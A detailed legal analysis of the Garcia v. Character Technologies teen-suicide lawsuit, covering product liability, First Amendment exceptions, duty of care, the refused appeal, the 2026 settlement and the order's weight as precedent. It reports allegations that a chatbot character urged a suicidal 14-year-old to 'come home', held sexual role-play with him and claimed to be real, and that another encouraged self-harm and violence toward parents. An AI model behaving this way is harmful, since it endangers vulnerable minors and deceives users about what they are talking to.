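At trial, Garcia would first have needed to prove that a particular feature, or the lack of one, made the app defective while Sewell was using it. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a safer design was available, but doing so would have especially helped Garcia by showing jurors a remedy that left the conversations unchanged. The consumer test could have hurt her because what the characters wrote would surprise a parent more than any design feature of an app rated for 12-year-olds.

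Garcia would then have had to connect the defect to Sewell's death, and her clearest design claims were among the weakest on this point. She alleged that her son looked for old devices when his parents took his phone, and that he once created a new email address to open another Character.AI account. A box asking for his date of birth would hardly have stopped him, so she would have needed evidence that a stronger check would have. A reporting tool would probably have made no difference, because Sewell felt he was in love with the character and his parents did not know about the conversations. The chatbot's human-like manner has a much stronger link to his death, but it is the hardest feature to separate from the words. The defendants could also have blamed his anxiety or his trouble at school.

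Jurors would have needed to read the conversations to understand how a defect could have led to the death. Under Judge Conway's limit, the court would probably have told them to use the messages only for that purpose and not to find the app defective because of what the characters had said, an instruction that is difficult to follow after reading a child's last messages.

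## What would follow if the output were held to be speech

A ruling that the chatbot's output is speech would not by itself have ended Garcia's case. People can win lawsuits over speech, including for defamation, threats or fraud. Volokh wrote in Lawfare in September 2024 that AI output is probably protected but that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply. Lyons (2026) takes the same view in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*.

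Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described the defendants as arguing that the First Amendment categorically barred all of Garcia's claims. Character Technologies conceded that its chatbots were "novel technology", Law360 reported, but called the principles requiring dismissal "long settled". "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. Judge Conway did not reach the argument for a categorical bar because she stopped at the question of whether the output is speech.

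### Lawsuits over television, songs and games

The company relied on a line of cases in which people blamed a death on something that the killer, or the person who died, had watched, heard or played. Four of these cases show how strong the precedent is.

Ronny Zamora was 15 when he shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbour in Miami Beach. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), he and his parents sued the three national television networks, alleging that he had been addicted to violent programmes since he was about five. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit, finding that broadcasters had no duty under Florida law to keep violence from a susceptible child, and that the First Amendment would not allow such a duty anyway. The family had not named any particular programme, so a network could not have known what to leave out.

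*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is the closest of the four to Garcia's case. John McCollum, who was 19 and had a history of emotional problems, killed himself after an evening listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents blamed several songs, including "Suicide Solution", and sued Osbourne and the record company. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal. It thought no reasonable person would take song lyrics for a literal command, and that neither the singer nor the company had meant anyone to die.

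*Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997) arose from the murder of a Texas state trooper, Bill Davidson, during a traffic stop. The killer had been listening to an album by the rapper Tupac Shakur and later blamed it for the shooting. Davidson's family sued Shakur and the companies behind the album. A federal judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, partly because the album had sold hundreds of thousands of copies and he knew of no other violence connected with it.

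The last case is *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Kentucky school shooting case in which the parents' product claim failed. Their negligence claim failed too, because the appeals court thought the makers of the games, film and websites could not have foreseen that a 14-year-old would react by killing his schoolmates. The court said that making companies pay for the effect of ideas on a criminal would raise serious constitutional problems. It treated this as a further reason not to recognise a duty, but did not rule that the First Amendment barred the claim.

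Volokh and Bambauer (2025) discussed other examples on a podcast two weeks before the order, including children who were hurt copying television stunts and a 14-year-old who died imitating something he had read about in *Hustler* magazine. A jury found for the boy's family, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

Courts rule this way mainly out of concern for everyone else in the audience. Volokh imagines a robot that scans library books and puts them online. If somebody read *Romeo and Juliet* there and committed suicide, a lawsuit against the robot's owner would threaten the many readers who are moved by the play but not harmed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a guide to wild mushrooms liable, even though two people who had relied on it needed liver transplants. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern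 Liability for AI* quotes the judges' worry that liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories".

So the company had good authority, but "long settled" was an overstatement. In three of the four cases someone had killed another person, which made it easier to call the harm unforeseeable. *James* left the constitutional question open. The judge in *Davidson* ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence, which is the stage Garcia was trying to reach.

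The medium also makes some difference. The court in *McCollum* stressed that a record involves no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners" to distinguish the case from *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). In *Weirum*, a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it.

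A Character.AI character responds immediately to what one person has just written. In that respect, Garcia's case is closer to *Weirum* than to a case about a record made years earlier. In other ways it is less like *Weirum*, because the radio station's staff planned the contest and announced it themselves.

### Incitement

The best-known exception to free-speech protection comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. The plaintiff would therefore have to prove intent, imminence and likelihood.

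Sewell's last exchange with the Daenerys character fits the second requirement better than any song does. When he suggested that he could come home right then, the character urged him to, and moments later he fatally injured himself. Likelihood is harder to establish, because the words were ambiguous, and Bambauer pointed out that the chatbot had earlier told him not to harm himself. Suicide also may not count as "lawless action", since it is not a crime in Florida, though the court in *McCollum* applied the test to a suicide.

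The incitement claim would fail for lack of intent. Volokh saw no purpose to promote suicide in the case, and Garcia insisted that an LLM has no intentions. She could have tried to show that the company knew its characters might encourage a suicidal child and released them anyway. But that would establish only recklessness, and the Supreme Court explained in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that incitement requires more, although recklessness is enough for threats. The justices designed the incitement test for people at rallies, and it doesn't cover inciting words that a machine produces without anyone intending them.

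### Words that help someone commit a crime

The First Amendment does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court extended this rule to a book. A contract killer had followed the instructions in *Hit Man*, a murder manual, when he killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. Their families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders, and the court let the suit go ahead.

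*Rice* is less helpful to plaintiffs than it looks because the publisher, to get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, agreed that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some would use the book to kill. Few companies will admit anything similar, and Character Technologies had not.

Courts have been more willing to punish one person who talks another into suicide. In 2019 the highest court of Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had told her boyfriend over the phone to go through with his suicide when he wavered. The conviction required only wanton or reckless conduct, and the judges rejected her free-speech defence. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court was more cautious in the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman. It struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but kept the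 ban on assisting it.

These are the closest human parallels to Garcia's allegations, since they involve private conversations with someone in obvious danger. But Carter knew her boyfriend and was listening to him as he hesitated. To use her case against Character Technologies, a plaintiff would need evidence that someone at the company had noticed what was happening to a particular user, or at least that staff had seen a monitoring system's warnings about it. Florida's statute would help less, because it covers only a person who "deliberately" assists a suicide.

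### Sexual material and minors

Garcia's allegations about sexual conversations have a stronger legal basis. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. The Court held that a state could treat the magazines as obscene for minors even though adults had a right to buy them. Under the modern test, material is obscene for minors if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a minor's prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by the standards of what suits minors, and has no serious value for them.

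In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the video game case, the Supreme Court refused to extend this exception from sex to violence. California had modelled its law on the one in *Ginsberg*, but the Court would not let it create a new category of unprotected speech for children. A court applying *Brown* would be unlikely to create a category for conversations about suicide, or for romantic ones that encourage emotional dependence.

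*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision on age checks for pornographic websites, gives governments more freedom to regulate sexual material. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny to the Texas law. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the check burdens adults only incidentally. But *Paxton* concerned a statute, which gives a company much more notice than a jury's finding after the fact that its app should have checked ages.

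The exception could apply to Garcia's case because text can be obscene without pictures and Sewell had mentioned his age in the chats. But the role-play that Judge Conway quotes consists mainly of kissing and may fall short of the test, so Garcia would have needed to rely on more explicit messages. A court would also have to decide what "taken as a whole" means for ten months of conversation, most of it not sexual. The most serious limit is causation. The exception would remove protection from the sexual messages but not from the farewell messages, so Garcia would have had to show that the sexual messages contributed to her son's death.

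Reason's *A Teen Killed Himself After Talking to a Chatbot* accepts that speech can be unprotected. It argues that Garcia conceded the chatbot was communicating ideas when she complained of sexually explicit messages, but it also calls those messages obscene when the reader is a minor. Calling them obscene is premature, because Judge Conway left open whether the chats broke the Florida statute the article mentions. Still, a court could hold that the output is speech and that the First Amendment does not protect that particular speech from a child's lawsuit.

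### Deceptive statements

The First Amendment protects advertising only if it is not misleading, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). A plaintiff does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to mislead. This exception for misleading advertising would easily apply to what the company told parents, such as an app store description or a rating for ages 12 and over.

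The commercial speech doctrine is less suited to a character's claim to be a real person. Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a sale, and a Daenerys character that says it is real is not selling anything in that message. Garcia could reply that Sewell was a paying subscriber and that the claim helped to keep him paying, but people also pay for novels, and that does not make novels commercial speech.

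If the statement is not commercial, the plaintiff has to prove fraud, which requires a knowing falsehood meant to deceive. Judge Conway had already held the consumer-protection claim to the stricter pleading rule for fraud, which required Garcia to specify the statements, how they misled her son and what the defendants gained. She thought Garcia had done so, but Garcia would still have had to prove the fraud. The company knew that its characters were not human, but it also displayed a reminder that everything they say is made up. A jury would have had to decide whether Garcia's 14-year-old son believed the character despite the reminder, and whether anyone at the company had wanted him to.

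### Rules that burden speech only incidentally

Lyons explains that courts treat laws that restrict speech without being aimed at it more leniently than laws aimed at a message. A content-based law, which depends on what someone says, must pass strict scrutiny. The government has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and it rarely succeeds. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a significant interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok to leave Chinese control or shut down in the United States, because Congress wanted to keep users' data from a foreign adversary.

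Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as the missing age check, might avoid strict scrutiny if they are aimed at what the app does rather than what it says. Lyons finds this argument appealing and compares the claims to *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In that case, an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on code for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the code did. He rejects the comparison because the alleged harm "flows entirely from what the chatbot said", and he concludes that strict scrutiny would apply and Garcia would probably lose.

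His main authority is *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court threw out a damages award against church members who had picketed near a marine's funeral with anti-gay signs. The father's claim for emotional distress did not mention any viewpoint, but it depended on what the signs said.

*Snyder* helps Lyons less than he suggests. The justices relied heavily on the fact that the signs dealt with public issues and stood on public land, and they noted that speech on purely private matters often gets less protection. A boy's romance with a character on his phone is clearly a private matter. Lyons is right about claims that attack the farewell messages themselves. He is less convincing about age checks, partly because he himself lists content-neutral age verification among the rules that could survive.

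### Negligence and the duty of care

Negligence is not on the usual lists of unprotected speech, yet people recover damages for careless words. Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida who teaches free speech and torts, gave the example of someone who tells a driver that no car is coming. If he is wrong and the driver crashes, she can sue him, and nobody thinks of the First Amendment. Bambauer said courts "almost avoid talking too clearly about" how negligence and free speech fit together. They often address the question indirectly by holding that a publisher owed no duty of care, as in *James*.

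Judge Conway's ruling on duty therefore matters to the speech question, although it does not mention speech. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. In Florida, a person normally has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide without having taken custody of them, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son but argued that their control over an app aimed at minors was enough. She cited no legal authority for this argument.

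Judge Conway found a duty on a different basis, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). Thomas McCain was operating a trenching machine in an area the power company had marked as safe when the blade hit a buried electric cable. Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" has a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions. Judge Conway added a condition from another Florida case, that the defendant must be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged many times that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. The judge concluded that by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

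This is compatible with the rule on suicide, but Judge Conway did not explain how. The suicide rule protects bystanders who fail to save someone, whereas *McCain* applies to people who create a danger, and Garcia alleged that the defendants had created one. Judge Conway left a bigger gap by citing *Zamora* elsewhere for the rights of listeners without mentioning that the judge in that case had found no duty under Florida law on comparable facts. She was entitled to prefer *McCain*, which is later and comes from the state's highest court. But *McCain* involved an electric cable, which injures people whatever they think about it, and the court did not decide whether the same duty applies when the danger is that somebody will be moved by what he reads.

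The day after the order, Bambauer approved of Judge Conway's limit on the product claims in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a post on the law professors' blog the Volokh Conspiracy. Bambauer's reason was that the limit kept the characters' ideas out of those claims and so avoided the usual free-speech defences. Bambauer's complaint was about the negligence claim, which had no such limit. Bambauer accepted that the death would not have happened without Character.AI, but did not think this justified a duty "to keep all people safe from their own expressive explorations" (quoted in Reason).

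Her position is more moderate than that line suggests. Bambauer's earlier article, *Negligent AI Speech*, took up the question of duty. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, she compares AI systems with products made of pure speech, with strangers and with professional advisers. The choice of comparison largely decides the result, because doctors owe patients a duty of care in what they say, while book authors generally owe readers none. On the podcast she doubted that Character Technologies was like a doctor, but asked what an ordinary person would owe a teenager who had become obsessed with that person and was visibly getting worse. She wanted courts to admit that the First Amendment applies and still let plaintiffs win when the need to prevent harm is well founded and closely tied to the facts.

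Volokh was willing to consider liability for someone who ignores warning signs in a one-to-one conversation, since that would not deter people from publishing books or talking normally about suicide. He would not extend it to chatbots, arguing that millions of people talk to them and that a program can't distinguish a suicidal user from one who is playing a part.

The first of his reasons is sound within limits, but the second is weaker now than when he gave it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a company can at least look for such signs. Bambauer anticipated this when she noted that online companies, unlike record labels, hold a long history of what each user has said and done. Volokh's remaining worry is what a company would do with that knowledge. It might hide bad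 news in search results from people it considered fragile, or make its chatbot refuse to talk to them normally. He conceded that the rules might differ for children, whose age an online service can often work out.

Bambauer also thought the company might argue that Sewell's death was unforeseeable if its chatbots help more people than they hurt. But a drug company can foresee that a medicine will harm a few patients even when it cures the rest, and it still has to warn them. The chatbots' overall benefit is more relevant to how much care is reasonable than to whether the company owes any. Volokh also warned against treating foreseeability as the whole test. A newspaper can foresee that a report about an accused child abuser may lead some reader to attack him, and courts don't hold it liable for that.

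### One allegation under both answers

Garcia alleged that the Daenerys character returned to the subject of suicide after Sewell had raised it. Suppose she sued for negligence on that alone, arguing that a careful company would not have released a chatbot that did this with a 14-year-old.

| Question | If the output is speech | If it is not speech |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company raise the First Amendment? | Yes, because the claim depends on what the character wrote | No, as far as the output is concerned |
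| Does an exception apply? | Probably not: a question about suicide is not incitement, deliberate assistance, sexual material or advertising | She needs none |
| Does the company owe a duty? | A court would have strong reason to say no, as in *McCollum* and *James* | Yes, if the court follows Judge Conway's reading of *McCain* |
| What must Garcia show to keep the claim alive? | Something that sets the case apart from a song, such as warning signs the company actually had | Plausible facts on carelessness and causation |
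| Could she use strict product liability instead? | No, because the claim is about an expression within the app | No, for the same reason |

If the output is speech, the claim probably fails on a motion to dismiss. Garcia's best chance would be a judge who accepted an exception for one-to-one conversations, and she would need to allege that the company's systems had recorded her son's earlier remarks about suicide and that the company did nothing. Otherwise the claim goes forward, but she still has to persuade a jury that the company was careless and that the character's questions led to his death. She could also lose before then if an appeals court read *McCain* more narrowly than Judge Conway did and found no duty under ordinary tort law, in which case it would not need to rely on the First Amendment.

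Whether the output is speech would matter less if Garcia complained instead about the lack of a helpline notice, which is a claim about the app's design. A court that considered the output speech could still award damages on that claim. The company might object that a compulsory notice forces it to speak, but courts have long accepted required factual warnings on dangerous products. Garcia would then need to prove that the helpline number would have made a difference to her son, who, by her account, wanted to be with Daenerys.

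## The refused appeal and the settlement

Within weeks of the order, Character Technologies and Google each asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal it immediately. She refused in July 2025, and the parties settled six months later without a trial.

### Why the defendants needed permission

Federal appeals courts normally hear appeals only from final decisions. Otherwise, the parties could appeal every ruling and a lawsuit might never reach trial. The rule can seem lopsided. If Judge Conway had granted the motions to dismiss, the case would have ended and Garcia could have appealed immediately. Because the judge denied them, the case continued, and the defendants would ordinarily have had to wait for a final judgment.

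Some claims of immunity are an exception. A police officer who claims immunity can often appeal before trial, because immunity is meant to spare officials the trial itself. This exception did not help Character Technologies, because a free-speech defence usually protects a defendant from liability, not from having to defend the case.

That left 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), which lets a trial judge certify an order for immediate appeal if three conditions are met:

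1. The order involves a controlling question of law.
2. There is substantial ground for difference of opinion on that question.
3. An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation.

The party seeking the appeal must show all three. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Certify* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Twitter had not done so. Even if the trial judge permits an appeal, the appeals court can decline to hear it. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, explained in *McFarlin v. Conseco Services* (2004) that such appeals should be rare and should raise questions of "pure" law that it can answer without studying the record.

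### The case for an immediate appeal

Character Technologies wanted the Eleventh Circuit to consider whether its chatbot's output is speech. In a separate motion, Google raised the question of whether supplying cloud services can make a company liable for aiding and abetting. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed one brief supporting Google's motion and another supporting Character Technologies. Both companies also wanted a stay, which would have paused the lawsuit during the appeal.

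FIRE (2025) argued that the speech question met all three conditions. On the first, it quoted *Ahrenholz v. Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois* (2000), in which another appeals court said that a party should not have to wait until the end of a case for an answer to a pure question of law. The quotation is apt, but the judges in *Ahrenholz* refused to hear the appeal because the defendants were disputing whether the evidence justified a trial, which is not the kind of legal question the statute covers.

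FIRE argued that judges could reasonably disagree, citing appeals courts that protect the process of creating speech as well as the result. One example was *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), which protected tattooing. A tattoo artist is a person, so the decision does not directly conflict with Judge Conway's doubts about LLM output. But the defendants hardly needed a direct conflict, because the judge had relied on the lack of settled law when she left the speech question open.

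The condition that an appeal might help end the case was harder to meet. FIRE argued that a ruling in the company's favour might dispose of the whole lawsuit, and that even a ruling against it would narrow the dispute. The first argument depends on the defendants' view that the First Amendment bars all of Garcia's claims. But the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also wanted an immediate appeal, wrote that protecting chatbot output would not rule out liability or determine how strictly courts should review burdens on that output. If they are right, the company could have won its appeal and still faced a trial.

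### Whether the wider importance of the question mattered

Much of the outside support for the appeal concerned people who were not in the case. FIRE warned that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which an appeals court broadly interpreted Section 230, the liability shield for online services. Hundreds of courts later followed the decision.

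*Zeran* is a weaker example than it looks, because the appeal was an ordinary one, taken after the trial judge had ruled for America Online and ended the case. It also shows that an early appellate decision can be as hard to undo as a trial judge's early mistake, which gives the first appeals court a reason to want a full record.

FIRE also relied on *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. The employees in *Elrod* had lost their jobs, or faced losing them, because of their party affiliation. Judge Conway's order did not stop Character Technologies from running its app or anyone from using it, but it exposed the company to the cost of a lawsuit and may have made other developers more cautious.

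EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology were more worried about legislators, who had introduced hundreds of bills on AI. They feared that even a temporary refusal to decide the speech question would encourage laws about what chatbots may say. A state might require chatbots to "teach the controversy" about evolution or forbid them to write wedding vows for same-sex couples. The concern is reasonable, but anyone challenging such a law could still have argued that the output is speech, and Judge Conway's order would not have bound the judge in that case.

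According to NetChoice, the order could deter investment and stifle the industry. NetChoice's summary describes the order as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. This common exaggeration was especially convenient here because an appeals court can more easily review a ruling on a legal question than a judge's decision to postpone that ruling.

In a reply quoted in Mealey's *Family* (2025), Garcia accepted that the First Amendment questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", but argued that answering them would do little to move the case forward. This was her best argument, because the statute's conditions concern progress in a particular lawsuit and do not mention the needs of an industry or of legislators.

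Judge Conway denied four requests from outside groups to file briefs, which she called unhelpful in a short docket entry. Mealey's reported this on 8 July in *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

### Why Judge Conway refused

A week later, MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported that she had turned down both companies. It gave two reasons:

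- The case would go forward even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her.
- Reviewing her ruling would require the Eleventh Circuit to analyse Garcia's factual allegations.

The first reason is strong for both motions. If the Eleventh Circuit had held that the chatbot's output is speech, Judge Conway would still have had to decide whether an exception applied and whether the claims about the app's design penalised speech. If Google had won on aiding and abetting, it would still have faced the claim that it made a component of the app.

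The defendants had a possible answer in *Yamaha Motor Corp. v. Calhoun* (1996), where the Supreme Court held that an appeals court hearing this kind of appeal may consider any issue fairly included in the order, not just the question the trial judge identified. The Eleventh Circuit could therefore have decided whether the First Amendment barred every claim. However, Judge Conway had not ruled on that question, and appeals courts are usually reluctant to decide an issue before the trial judge has. The statute also requires only that an appeal "may" materially advance the end of the case, so the survival of some claims would not by itself have ruled out an appeal. But those claims would have needed much of the same evidence.

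The second reason fits Google's motion better than Character Technologies', because whether Google gave substantial assistance depends on what it supplied and knew, while whether output is speech depends on facts about the chatbot only if a human being must have chosen the message. MLex does not specify which motion this reason addressed. If Judge Conway meant it for both, she was treating the speech question as dependent on how the chatbot works, which would be consistent with her leaving it open in May.

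Both reasons are consistent with the speech question being debatable, and MLex mentions no change to what she had written about it. Refusing to certify an order does not change it, so "not prepared to hold" remained her position.

FIRE had argued that a judge who hesitates because higher courts have given no guidance should let them provide it. The argument has some merit, since the judge in Garcia had cited the unsettled law as a reason for waiting and then declined to send the question to the court that could settle it. But she had also been waiting for facts, which an immediate appeal would not have produced.

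Refusals like this are common. In March 2025, the judge in the federal social media litigation refused to let Meta and the other companies appeal immediately, even though one of their proposed questions was whether the First Amendment barred a duty of care. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Denied Prompt Appeal in Schools’ Addiction Suit* reports that she feared an appeal would break up the combined litigation. The defendants in *Garcia* had almost no way to challenge the refusal, because the statute leaves the decision to the trial judge.

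### The new complaint and the renewed motion

Garcia had filed a second amended complaint on 1 July, while Judge Conway was still considering the requests to appeal. The 112-page complaint made ten claims. It added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff, and dropped Alphabet and the claims that the judge had dismissed or that Garcia had agreed to withdraw. MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025) reported that the new complaint also gave more detail about Google's alleged aiding and abetting and about the app's technical design.

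Garcia's new complaint was another practical reason not to send the May order to the Eleventh Circuit. An amended complaint normally replaces the earlier one, so the appeal would have concerned allegations she had since rewritten. The added technical detail might also have helped either side on the speech question by showing how much people at the company determined what the characters wrote.

Shazeer renewed his objection to the court's jurisdiction in August. Garcia had sent him written requests within a week of the May order and had given notice that she wanted to question him under oath. In his motion, an exhibit to Garcia's Senate testimony, he argued that the evidence had not helped her. Even if he had founded the company to escape Google's safety rules, he argued, that would not be the kind of misconduct, such as hiding assets or defrauding creditors, that lets a court disregard a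 corporation.

Shazeer's motion was about the court's authority over him, not about whether chatbot output is speech. Character Technologies would have been more likely to raise the speech defence again in a motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial once the parties have gathered their evidence. The company could then have told the judge how it trained the model and what instructions the characters received. The parties settled before Judge Conway ruled on any such motion.

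Law360 reported in June 2025 that another judge assigned to the case had recused himself after a lawyer from Munger, Tolles & Olson said that the two had discussed the case the year before, when the judge was still in private practice. Judge Conway remained in charge.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement through mediation. It covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a "settlement in principle", which usually means the parties have agreed on the main terms but still have to complete the final documents.

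Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants settled four other cases at the same time. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, lists two suits in Colorado, one in New York, and an earlier one for two Texas families. One of the settled cases involved a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

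The parties did not disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much the defendants paid, how they divided the cost or whether they promised to change the app. Character Technologies had already announced in October 2025, before the settlement, that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. About a week after the settlement, Duffy reported, the company and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement that praised the company's recent safety work and said they would keep working together.

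A defendant may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, the release of internal documents or a grieving mother's appearance before a jury, so the settlement is not evidence that the company expected to lose on free speech. It also spared both sides the risk of an unfavourable appellate ruling on whether chatbot output is speech.

### What the court record shows about the dismissal

Judge Conway dismissed the case on 7 January, the day she received the notice, according to Legal Newsline. The dismissal was conditional at first. The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement, or reopen the case if they had good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. On 10 April the court gave them more time to request an agreed final order or reopen the case.

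The extension appears in a footnote to a June 2026 order on lawyers' fees by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026). The firm Newsome Law had claimed a share of the settlement, saying that one of its employees had worked on the case from about 31 January 2025 and had signed an agreement with the family. The court struck out the claim because the firm's records showed that she had worked for a different firm at the time, and because Newsome Law produced no signed agreement. The court did not disclose the settlement amount in the order.

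The June order also does not specify whether the dismissal was with prejudice, which would prevent the family from suing again over the same claims. Judges in this district often make a post-settlement dismissal permanent once the deadline for reopening the case has passed, but neither the June order nor the news reports confirm that this happened here or that the parties completed the settlement.

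Parties who settle sometimes ask the judge to vacate, or formally cancel, an earlier decision. Character Technologies had an obvious reason to want the May 2025 order vacated, and it could naturally have asked for this in an agreed final order. Neither the June 2026 order nor the news coverage of the settlement mentions such a request, and the public record does not show that Judge Conway withdrew or revised her earlier order.

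## How much legal weight the order keeps

The settlement ended Garcia's case but did not erase the order, which remains in the law reports, where any lawyer can cite it. The order was not final, does not bind other courts, and does not stop the defendants from arguing again that chatbot output is protected speech. Its influence therefore depends on how persuasive its reasoning is.

### Does it bind other courts?

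Only higher courts set precedent that binds a federal trial judge. A published Eleventh Circuit decision binds every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and a Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every court in the country. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), Justice Elena Kagan quoted a standard treatise in footnote 7 to explain that a federal district judge's decision is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, or "even upon the same judge in a different case".

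Judge Conway herself could reach a different answer in her next chatbot case, though she would probably be slow to do so. The Eleventh Circuit wrote in *McGinley v. Houston* (2004) that judges ought to give great weight to their own earlier decisions. Judge Conway did so in *Garcia* when she dismissed the emotional-distress claim, relying on her own 2014 ruling, which she introduced with the words "This Court has previously held".

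Some judges have put the rule differently. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) highlighted *Kerr v. Hurd*, in which a federal judge in Ohio wrote that the court was "bound" to follow its own judgments. The judge cited a 1927 New York case, but the judge in that case had invoked only comity, the courtesy that judges of the same court show each other, and did not follow the earlier ruling. *Camreta* came out a year after *Kerr*. Although Kagan's footnote was an aside in a case about appeals courts, a lawyer who relied on *Kerr* today would have little success.

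The order has even less force where it deals with state law. When Judge Conway decided that Character.AI could be a product, she was predicting how Florida's highest court would rule. Florida state judges don't have to accept that prediction. If the Florida Supreme Court held that apps are not products, this part of the order would no longer be a reliable guide to Florida law, even if no court had reversed it.

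### Was it final?

The order was interlocutory, meaning it decided an issue without ending the case. Under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may revise such an order at any time before a judgment that resolves all the claims. Judge Conway could therefore have reconsidered the speech question once she had evidence about how the company trained its model, and held that the output was speech.

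Judge Conway's view remained provisional after the case was dismissed in January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida left the parties free to request a "stipulated final order", but that would not make her view final, because such an order records only what the parties have agreed. Unless someone reopened the case, no one was left to ask her to revise her view, so a sentence she wrote for one stage of the lawsuit became her last statement on the subject in that case.

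Lawyers often cite interlocutory orders. Judge Conway herself relied partly on one, the 2023 ruling on a motion to dismiss in the federal social media litigation. Because her order also decided a motion to dismiss, it is evidence that allegations like Garcia's can survive a First Amendment objection at the outset, but not that they would have survived the company's evidence or an appeal. Goldman warned in his post on the order that such intermediate wins may give plaintiffs false hope about how these lawsuits will end.

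### Can Character.AI and Google argue the point again?

A family suing Character Technologies over another death might argue that the company has already lost on the speech question and cannot litigate it again. The family would need to rely on issue preclusion, which a plaintiff who took no part in the first case can sometimes use, as the Supreme Court held in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979).

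In *Arizona v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) took the general rule on the effect of earlier rulings from the *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*. A party may not contest an issue again if the parties litigated it, a court actually decided it, and the decision was essential to a valid and final judgment. The speech question in *Garcia* meets only one of these requirements.

| Requirement | What happened in *Garcia* | Met? |
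|---|---|---|
| The parties actually litigated the issue | Both sides briefed it, and the judge heard oral argument on the motions | Yes |
| The court decided it | Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech | No |
| There was a valid and final judgment | The order was interlocutory, and the parties then settled | No |
| The judgment depended on the decision | No judgment on the merits followed | No |

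The family's best reply would be that courts do not always require a formal final judgment. Under another section of the same Restatement, a ruling can be preclusive if it is "sufficiently firm", and according to the commentary, a full hearing and a reasoned opinion count in favour of firmness. Judge Conway provided both. But under the same commentary, courts should refuse preclusion when the earlier decision was "avowedly tentative", a description that fits her speech ruling closely. Her rulings on the users' rights and on product liability are firmer in tone, so a plaintiff would have a slightly stronger argument for preclusion on those issues. They were still open to revision, though, and no appeals court had a chance to correct them.

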